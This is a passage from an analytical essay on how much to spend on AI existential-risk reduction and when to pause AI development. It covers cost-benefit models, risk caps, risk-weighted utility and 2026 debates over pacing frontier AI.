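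The choice of objective greatly affects how much a planner spends on safety, even though every planner in the table would prefer a safer launch. With a starting risk of 1%, raising spending from 27% to 100% of GDP lowers the remaining risk only from 0.58% to 0.50%. Spending all of GDP on safety would leave nothing for food, so even the planner in the bottom row would have to stop earlier if mass starvation counted as a catastrophe.

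### Lashkari's criticisms

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at a conference, the economist Danial Lashkari praises the paper for taking on an important question with little data, but doubts the comparison with Covid. The pandemic's deaths were easy to identify and the cost of avoiding them was clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, and the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on it.

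He also questions the probabilities. The survey of AI researchers may reflect overconfidence or the way its questions were framed, and some critics think its organisers' concern about existential risk shaped the results. An error here would matter a lot, because the best share for people now alive rises from zero at a 1% risk to 15.8% at 10%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that this literature takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

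Lashkari suggests that a planner who doesn't know the probability of catastrophe might plan for the highest in a plausible range. If the range ran from 1% to 10%, this planner would spend as though the risk were 10%. This moves the planner towards minimising catastrophe, but the planner still limits spending because its cost counts.

He also objects to treating safety spending as separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so a planner can't choose the two independently. A rule requiring long testing, for instance, costs money and delays the benefits. The decision will also change as people learn more, whereas Jones's planner chooses once.

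Finally, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and how the model should treat catastrophes that kill nobody, such as an extreme concentration of power. The value of a statistical life gives no price for either, because it is based on the wages people want for risking their own lives, not on what they would pay for humanity to continue or to remain free.

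Jones told Gilson (2026), for an article published by Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without working out an ideal budget. They ask whether a set of projects would pass the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. The projects cover pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

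They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to put the chance of one at about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

If the projects lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the world population is below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only they are counted.

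Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to be conservative. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and a cut that size would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the government's main value of life and a 3% discount rate as well, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The argument depends on a judgement about how much the projects would lower the risk. On the conservative figures, the whole set fails a cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. The AI projects are much easier to justify because they account for at most $10 billion of the cost. They would be worth funding if they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

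A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, objected that the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, around 2,000 times less than the $10 million at which Jones values one. A donor who cares equally about everyone should make that comparison. But cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million lives on average, which would still be worth $40 billion at $5,000 each. The American government is in a different position because it spends its citizens' money, and they care more about their own safety.

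### The price of full weight on the future

If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept great hardship now for a tiny reduction in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents live cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would not tolerate such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments to follow cost-benefit analysis instead.

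They argue that longtermists would lose little by this, because the best projects are cheap enough to pass the ordinary test and later projects reduce risk by less, since they overlap with earlier ones. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Halving either probability lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, from 1% to 0.5%. Halving the other one afterwards lowers it by only 0.25 points, to 0.25%.

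Shulman and Thornley claim that longtermists would lose little if safety spending were limited to what people now alive would pay for. Whether that is true depends on how effective the cheap projects are. In the recalculated version of Jones's model, with a starting risk of 10%, people now alive would pay for enough research to lower the risk to 6.7%, and no budget could lower it below 5%. With a starting risk of 1%, they would pay for nothing, and longtermists would lose all the safety that money could buy. The claim seems more plausible for AI than it does in this second case, because some safety projects cost only a few million dollars, but it depends on research that nobody has done yet.

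The two policies can also rank projects differently within a fixed budget. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war is a good way to save lives soon, but a less effective way to reduce existential risk. A planner who minimises existential risk would move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics. The planner would also pay for refuges, which would save few people now alive but could let civilisation recover.

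Cost-benefit analysis can include some of this if citizens want it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year to protect the long-term future, for example, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

### What people spend now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, but that figure is now far out of date. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about a dozen philanthropic funders whose AI safety grants totaled roughly $550 million in 2025 and are expected to total $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other.

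The list leaves out governments and AI companies. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Companies' spending is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates computing from other costs but has no category for safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated from staffing that companies' spending on safety is negligible compared with their spending on making their systems more powerful. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

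The philanthropic total for 2026 is about 0.006% of US GDP. If all safety spending were five times that total, it would be $9 billion, or about 0.03% of GDP. Jones's 1% would be about $280 billion, and even the corrected version of his simple calculation gives more than five times the $9 billion. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of publications on AI concern safety.

The gap is good evidence of underspending for anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks that more money would buy useful research. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the case for spending more depends on the next projects being much more effective than Jones's full model assumes. Philanthropists already give more to AI safety than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI in their set of projects, so their calculation alone doesn't show that the next billion would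 be as well spent.

More money for AI safety may come from new AI wealth, which the head of Coefficient Giving expects to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This increase depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, so funding for safety research would grow with the value of the companies whose systems create the risk.

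## Can a model cap catastrophe risk and still weigh benefits?

Gan's regulator minimises the hazard of catastrophe within a fixed budget. A modeller can also do the reverse and look for the policy with the highest expected value among those whose probability of catastrophe stays under a fixed cap:

maximise E[V | π] subject to P(catastrophe | π) ≤ α

Here π is a policy, V is the value of the outcome and α is the cap. The model first rejects every policy whose probability of catastrophe exceeds α, then ranks the rest by expected value. A planner with a 1% cap can launch an AI once the risk is no more than 1%, whereas a planner who only minimises the probability of an AI catastrophe never launches. A cap also fits the argument from consent, which supports limiting the risk that anyone may impose without permission.

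### Safety-first rules

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule for investors in 1952. An investor decides what result would be a disaster, such as bankruptcy, and then chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of that result. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) adds that the investor must stay within a budget and that the portfolio's expected result must be at or above the disaster level.

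Roy's rule is the catastrophe-minimising objective applied to money. *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same 0-or-1 score for whether an outcome reaches a threshold. Lester Telser's 1955 version also accounts for benefits, because the investor maximises expected return while keeping the probability of disaster under a limit. In 1959, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming, a general method for problems in which a condition must hold with at least a given probability. Engineers now use it to design chemical plants whose raw materials vary in quality.

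Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, showed that no utility function can reproduce the choices of an investor with a fixed cap on risk. Under expected utility theory, a large enough gain can always make up for a small enough increase in risk, but an investor at the cap rejects any increase in risk, however large the gain.

A fixed cap on the chance of ruin can also lead to a choice that no constant penalty for ruin would justify. In Arzac's example, three portfolios have a 35%, 55% and 75% chance of ruin, and their expected final wealth is 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor with a 60% cap chooses the second. But tossing a coin between the first and third also gives a 55% chance of ruin, with a higher expected wealth of about 1.0. An investor who applies a constant penalty per unit of ruin probability would therefore prefer either the first or the third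 portfolio to the second, whatever the size of the penalty.

Arzac instead subtracts from expected wealth a fixed penalty multiplied by the probability of ruin. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) similarly splits the expected social cost of a technology into the cost without a catastrophe and a catastrophe premium multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe. The penalty keeps the trade-off between risk and benefit, but somebody has to choose its size. Ayres (1986) casts doubt on this approach, arguing that formal utility maximisation can lead to policies that fail to avoid catastrophes even when avoiding them would be fairly cheap.

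### Numerical limits in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Safety regulators already use numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that cap and the lower figure, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, so they can weigh the cost of another safety measure against the risk it would remove. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

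The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants similar limits for AI. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports his suggestion that people might accept an extinction risk from AI of about one in 100 million, comparable to the risk from an asteroid. The one-in-ten risk that some company heads acknowledge is ten million times higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

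In a statement to the US Senate, Russell said developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Separate limits would avoid one weakness of the 0-or-1 node, which gives all catastrophes the same score.

Most current AI thresholds are based on a model's capabilities rather than the probability of catastrophe. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI risk thresholds, and 16 developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that state which model capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards or a pause in deployment. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons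 identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

Two of the cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected in January 2026 describe capabilities without giving a numerical probability of harm. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The developer Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find such flaws. The probability of harm would also depend on the safeguards, the attackers and the defences, which Ziosi and colleagues say capability thresholds often neglect.

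Passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show that Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the events that could cause them. But the framework's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" those events, which again is not a probability. A modeller who wants to cap the probability of catastrophe therefore can't take that cap from the companies' frameworks.

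### The price of waiting for each cap

In the earlier example, launching today carries a 20% risk, and safety progress cuts that risk by 10% a year, so k is 0.105. A planner who launches as soon as the cap α allows waits ln(0.20/α)/k years.

Each cap also implies a price for a year of waiting, as a share of a good future's value. Solving Binder's timing rule for that price gives

price = k × α/(1 − α)

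The following figures are illustrative. The last column uses Bostrom's assumptions, including the constant death rate that makes too many people die early.

| Cap on launch risk | Wait | Implied price of a year | Expected life-years per person now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, launch today | None | – | 1,120 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.2% | 1,075 |
| 5% | 13.2 years | 0.55% | 968 |
| 1% | 28.4 years | 0.11% | 701 |

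A 1% cap suits a planner who cares only about humanity's survival and puts the background hazard at about 0.1% a year. On the same assumptions, people now alive lose 2.4% for each year of waiting, so even a 10% cap makes them wait longer than is justified by their own life-years. If the cap is written as a penalty of Arzac's kind, 1% is right for them only if a failed launch is about 18 times as bad as a successful one is good. For a 10% cap, that ratio is about 0.9.

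Russell's limit of one in 100 million would mean waiting 160 years, which is as long as a planner would wait if they gave full weight to a billion-year future and saw no other hazards. People can support that limit without being longtermists, for instance if they think it is wrong to impose a larger risk on others.

The implied tradeoff rate between risk and delay also depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, a 1% cap would mean waiting 298 years, at an implied rate of 0.01%. A planner who kept the original rate of 0.11% would instead launch after 73 years, at a risk of 9.6%. So anyone who picks a cap because its delay looks reasonable should reconsider it if progress is faster or slower than expected.

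### Where a cap gives bad advice

Suppose the cap is 1%, and one policy has a 1.01% risk and a value of 100 if the world survives. Another has a 0.99% risk and a value of 50. The model chooses the second, giving up half the value of the future to lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so the choice may depend on error in the estimate. A company that wants to launch also has a strong incentive to find a reason to lower its estimate from 1.01% to 0.99%.

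A cap can also lead planners to adopt plans they later have to abandon. Suppose a launch would carry a 2% risk, but there is an even chance that parliament will ban it first. Today, the plan to launch carries a 1% risk, so it meets a 1% cap. If parliament then allows the launch, the risk rises to 2% and exceeds the cap. Planners could avoid this by applying the cap only at the moment of launch, but then they couldn't use it to compare longer plans.

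Sometimes no option meets the cap. In Arzac's example, every portfolio has at least a 35% chance of ruin, so a lower cap leaves the investor with no recommendation. The same can happen with AI if the cap covers catastrophes from every cause. With the launch risk in the table and a background hazard of 1% a year, the total risk is at least 15.6% whatever the launch date, so no date meets a 10% cap. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, any wait between about 17 and 50 years meets a 5% cap, but no wait meets a 1% cap.

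Even an immediate pause may not keep catastrophe risk below a cap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms, with risk that depends on how far AI capabilities exceed a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily as research advances, so capabilities already above it keep creating risk during a pause until the threshold reaches them. Suppose capabilities are two units above the threshold, the threshold rises by half a unit a year, and each unit of excess adds one percentage point to the yearly risk. The pause must last four years, and the total risk over that time is about 3.9%, so the firms cannot meet a 1% cap whatever they do.

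When no option meets the cap, the usual repair is to use Roy's rule, which chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) places Roy's rule in a tradition that includes lexicographic preferences, in which no amount of anything else can make up for a lower chance of survival. The repaired rule gives survival that priority only above the cap. A planner facing a 10% cap would give up any amount of other benefits to reduce the risk from 11% to 10.9%. Once the risk was under 10%, the planner would reject any further reduction that lowered expected value.

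Capping the risk of each project doesn't cap the total risk. Ten launches with independent 1% risks have a combined risk of 9.6%, and 69 have an even chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the total over ten launches below 1%, each would have to stay near 0.1%. Governments would then have to divide that 1% among countries, and each government would have to divide its share among companies.

The way AI developers now measure risk makes this problem worse. Ziosi and colleagues find that many measure marginal risk, the amount of risk a new model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each model adds one percentage point of risk to the last, each passes a test that allows a one-point increase, and after ten models the risk has risen by ten points. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system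 to be at least as safe.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility makes a planner more cautious without a fixed limit. Utility curvature makes each extra benefit count for less, whereas risk weighting leaves the values alone and changes how much their probabilities count. For a gamble with a bad outcome worth u₁ and a good outcome worth u₂, which has probability p, the score is

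u₁ + R(p) × (u₂ − u₁)

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use R(p) = p^1.5, which counts a 50% chance of the good outcome as about 35%. That person would rather have 36 units for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing. If there are more than two outcomes, the rule multiplies the gain from each outcome to the next better one by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one.

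This amount of caution reverses the result for the three-year pause when only people now alive count. In undiscounted life-years, launching at a 20% risk scores 1,120 and pausing to reduce the risk to 15% scores 1,107. If the planner treats the launch's success as a single gamble for everyone, launching scores 1,002 and pausing scores 1,021 after risk weighting. Risk weighting favours the safer launch here because catastrophe is the worst outcome in the model.

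Risk aversion can favour extinction if some surviving worlds are worse than extinction. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* considers three futures: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives or a trillion miserable ones. If extinction is worth zero and the miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, a planner who maximises expected value prefers survival when the happy future is more likely than the miserable one. A risk-averse planner who gives a probability p of the happy future a weight of R(p) = p^1.5 prefers survival only when that probability is above 63%.

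*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) develops the argument with four futures. The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time. Values are in years of extremely happy life, and the last column shows each future's weight when R(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after risk weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
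| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

One imaginary charity lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and another raises it by the same amount by making a peaceful extinction more likely. The chances of the other futures change in proportion. By expected value, the first charity beats doing nothing by about a billion happy life-years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. After risk weighting, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so the ranking reverses and the charity that raises the chance of extinction comes first.

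A second argument extends this to people who aren't cautious themselves. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers who all value the summit equally and fear injury equally. Five would accept the risk of going on and three would not, and the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who chooses for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them when the choice could harm them. The planner could do this by averaging everyone's R, with larger weights for cautious people. If most people are cautious, now and in the future, even a planner who likes taking risks might then have to prefer extinction.

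Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's account of value. Pettigrew remains agnostic and doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Counting a flourishing civilisation's art and science as further goods, which a miserable civilisation can't cancel out, does little to avoid the result. With R(p) = p^1.5, hastening extinction still ranks higher if these goods make the happy future 2.5 times as valuable, and with R(p) = p^1.6 it ranks higher even if they make it eight times as valuable.

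The result depends much more on how likely the happy future is. If its probability were above about 1 in 10,000, and it were still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the planner with R(p) = p^1.5 would prefer to prevent extinction. Risk weighting sharply reduces the influence of very unlikely good outcomes, and Pettigrew assumes the happy future is very unlikely. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of a long and happy future can therefore be cautious in Buchak's sense and still want humanity to survive.

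A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a forum version of the paper, questioned the need for risk weighting. Pettigrew supports risk weighting with the example of a birdwatcher who prefers a reserve with 49 new species for certain to one with an even chance of 100 or none. The commenter replied that seeing no birds might cause an immediate bad feeling. That would lower the value of the outcome, so ordinary expected utility would explain the choice.

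*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, argues that even strong caution wouldn't justify hastening extinction, because it might be better to reduce the risks that future people will face. For AI, that could mean working to prevent a permanent tyranny, which would make the miserable future less likely without making the happy one less likely. The paper also points out that actions today affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* adds that nobody knows how to combine people's attitudes to risk when different people would exist in different outcomes. This weakens the argument from the climbers, since they all exist whether or not the leader turns back.

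### Combining moral views

A planner who is unsure which moral view is right can score each policy under several views and weight the scores by how plausible each view seems. But the views have different scales. In the three-year example, launching scores 1,120 and pausing 1,107 under a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive. Under an impersonal view that gives a million-year future full weight, launching scores 800,000 and pausing 849,997. If the planner is 99% confident in the person-affecting view and 1% confident in the impersonal view, the weighted totals are about 9,109 for launching and 9,596 for pausing. Pausing scores higher because of a view the planner almost entirely rejects, and it would do so at any confidence in that view above about 0.03%.

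That calculation assumes a year is worth the same on both scales. The person-affecting view gives no way to convert between them, since it holds that the extra lives don't count at all. One alternative is to score the best option under each view as 1 and the worst as 0. With only two options, the planner then follows whichever view it holds with more than 50% confidence, which in this case means launching.

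But this method makes the choice depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the planner adds a reckless launch with a 50% risk, the worst option under both views. The original launch and the pause now look almost equally good for people alive today, while the pause still looks clearly better for future generations. The planner would then need more than 82% confidence in the person-affecting view to launch, so adding the reckless launch would make a planner with 70% confidence switch from launching to pausing.

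The planner could avoid this by fixing the scales in advance, for example by counting a launch today that is certain to succeed as 1 on both. Suppose a planner cares equally about the life-years of people now alive and about humanity's survival. The launch risk is 20% today, safety research cuts it by 10% a year, and civilisation faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The best wait is then 6.6 years, which brings the launch risk down to 10%, so a 10% cap would require the same wait. If safety research cut the risk by only 1% a year, this planner would launch today, while the 10% cap would require a wait of 69 years.

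## Do people who disagree about a pause differ over values or over probabilities?

A planner who splits their weight between people now alive and humanity's survival still has only one set of probabilities. People who argue about a real pause often differ over probabilities as well as objectives, which makes it hard to see what divides them. One test is to replace a person's objective with their opponent's while keeping their probabilities, then restore the objective and replace the probabilities, checking each time whether their verdict on the pause changes. The disagreement is about facts if only the new probabilities change the verdict, and about values if only the new objective does. Sometimes either change is enough, and sometimes it takes both.

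The probabilities have to include the effects of a pause as well as the risk of launching today. Two people can agree that launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and still disagree about a pause, because one expects safety research to halve that risk during the pause and the other expects AI development to move to a less careful country.

### The test on Bostrom's tables

Bostrom worked out the best launch date for the same risks and rates of safety progress under several objectives, all of which count only people now alive. Some of his results are:

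| Risk today | Yearly safety progress | Life-years | Life-years, discounted at 3% | The same, with life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 50% | 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |
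| 80% | None | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 99% | None | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

At a 1% risk, all three planners launch at once unless safety research cuts the risk by 99% a year, and even then they wait less than two months. At a 99% risk with no safety progress, none of them ever launches. Between these extremes, the objective can determine whether a planner ever launches. With a 50% risk and no progress, adding a 3% discount rate changes the advice from launching today to never launching. With fast safety progress, the objective matters less, and all three planners wait three or four years.

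Suppose two people both expect a 50% risk and no progress, but only the second discounts later years, and so only the first wants to launch. They disagree purely about values. If new evidence lowered the risk to 20%, the second person would want to launch too. Evidence can therefore settle a disagreement caused by values, which is useful because people change their estimates more readily than their ethics.

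The agreement at 1% doesn't extend to every objective. A planner who counts only AI catastrophes still never launches. With 10% yearly progress, a planner who gives full weight to a billion-year future and sees no other hazards would wait about 130 years. If other hazards had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about seven months.

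### How far apart the probabilities are

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. His estimate is well above the median of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers that Jones used.

Forecasters with no special knowledge of AI tend to give lower probabilities of catastrophe than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 0.38%. The institute later brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The worried group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and weeks of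 discussion hardly narrowed the gap. These results are several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%.

The next table is only an illustration. It uses figures from this range as the risk from launching today, and it assumes safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard to civilisation of 0.1% a year.

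| Launch risk today | Who gives a figure like this | Best wait for the life-years of people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Median superforecaster | None | None |
| 3% | Median AI expert in the tournament | None | 11 years |
| 10% | Median AI researcher, on one question | None | 22 years |
| 50% | Irving | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 90% | Soares's more pessimistic experts | 15 years | 43 years |

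A superforecaster and Irving would disagree about a pause even if they shared either of these two objectives, so their dispute is about facts. Two people who both accept the 3% figure, or both accept the 10% figure, could disagree about a pause solely because their values differ. The typical surveyed expert's estimate falls in this middle range, where the choice of objective matters most.

The middle range is narrower with realistic death rates. If about 0.8% of people died each year, instead of Bostrom's 2.5%, the planner for people now alive would start to wait once the risk reached around 6%. At a 10% risk, both planners would then want a pause of at least several years.

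The forecasts also measure something slightly different from launch risk. A superforecaster might give a low chance of extinction by 2100 because they doubt anyone will build superintelligence by then, or because they expect governments to stop a dangerous launch. They could still think that launching today would be very dangerous, so an argument over their 0.38% would not address the risk of a launch.

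### Near-certain doom and the closed bridge

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they propose that nations ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms.

With probabilities like Yudkowsky and Soares's, the objective hardly affects whether to pause. Even a planner who counts only people now alive would wait 35.5 years in Bostrom's model, given a 99% risk and 1% yearly safety progress. The objective can still affect how long the ban should last. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Someone who counted only the life-years of people now alive would need to expect almost no safety progress to support a ban that outlasted all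 those people. Anyone who also cares about later generations can support such a ban more easily.

Soares doesn't rely only on a high probability of catastrophe, however. He says that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, officials would close it immediately. This implies that he would probably still stop AI development if he lowered his own estimate to the 2–20% range, where Bostrom's planner would launch within months. If that inference is right, he seems to apply something like a cap on acceptable risk.

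The bridge comparison also depends on people losing little by not crossing. Drivers can take another road, whereas Bostrom's heart patient will die without the operation. People who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe may still disagree about which comparison fits, depending on how much good they expect from AI and whether they count deaths from old age as a reason to hurry.

Bostrom differs from them over both probabilities and values. He considers much lower risks and counts only people now alive. Changing either the risk or the objective can turn a brief delay into a long pause. At a 20% risk with 10% progress, replacing his objective with humanity's survival lengthens the best wait from 8.1 months to 29 years in the earlier example. Keeping his objective but raising the risk to 95% lengthens it to 15.5 years.

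### A letter that people with different values could sign

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They want the option to buy time but don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories hope for a "dramatically better future" but don't say whether benefits to people alive now matter more than benefits to later generations, or the reverse. They also give no probability of catastrophe, citing only "a real risk" that AI advances faster than people can understand or control it. Almost any objective can support their request, because being able to wait benefits a planner who might later want to.

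Suppose someone counts only undiscounted life-years, expects 10% yearly safety progress, and will soon learn from tests whether the launch risk is 5% or 50%. At 5%, they launch at once and never use the tools for pausing. At 50%, launching at once gives an average of 700 years of life, while waiting 9.4 years gives about 909. Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 50%, the ability to wait is worth about 21 years of life per person, before subtracting any harm from having the tools.

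The signatories disagree in their comments about the next step. Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may urgently need an international slowdown or an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz quotes another OpenAI signatory, under the name viemccoy, who opposes stopping and, for the sake of "eliminating death and disease", promises to fight any permanent pause. The signatories' shared request for tools is therefore weak evidence that they agree about when to use them.

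### A slowdown without a pause

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and has since proposed a slowdown of his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he suggests that a company that develops a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation of AI. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

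Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because he believes that people can build it safely, and because he sees great benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Most of these benefits would reach people now alive, so those people seem to have a large place in his objective, though he doesn't say that later generations count for less.

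Amodei rejects the idea that disaster has a fixed probability, like the roll of a die, because developers' choices change the risk. He thinks the right choices can make it "very small". He also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would stop. By his own account, then, new facts would change his position even if his values stayed the same.

Amodei argues in the September essay that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If that means halving the risk each year, a planner who counted life-years would do best to wait one or two years if the risk today were about 7–14%, and four or five months if it were 4–5%. These figures are inferences from Bostrom's model, which Amodei doesn't use, but they show that a modest risk would justify a slowdown of the size he describes.

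The actual delay would probably be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60–90 day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Five more months of safety work would lower a 20% risk of catastrophe to 19.1% if that work cuts the risk by 10% a year, or to 15% if it halves the risk each year.

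Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, not one or two. If China refused to cooperate, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing the race. He shares Amodei's concern about who builds AI first, so their main disagreement appears to be about how quickly safety research can succeed and whether the United States can gain enough time without China's cooperation, which are questions of fact. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

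Anthropic's first step is an experimental waiting period of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that only six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous systems, in which case the waits would total just 12 weeks. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a slightly slower car is still likely to go over the edge, and he wants the car to stop. A lower estimate of the risk might soften his view, but it wouldn't meet his separate demand that most of the world's people consent to the launch.

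### An argument for acceleration

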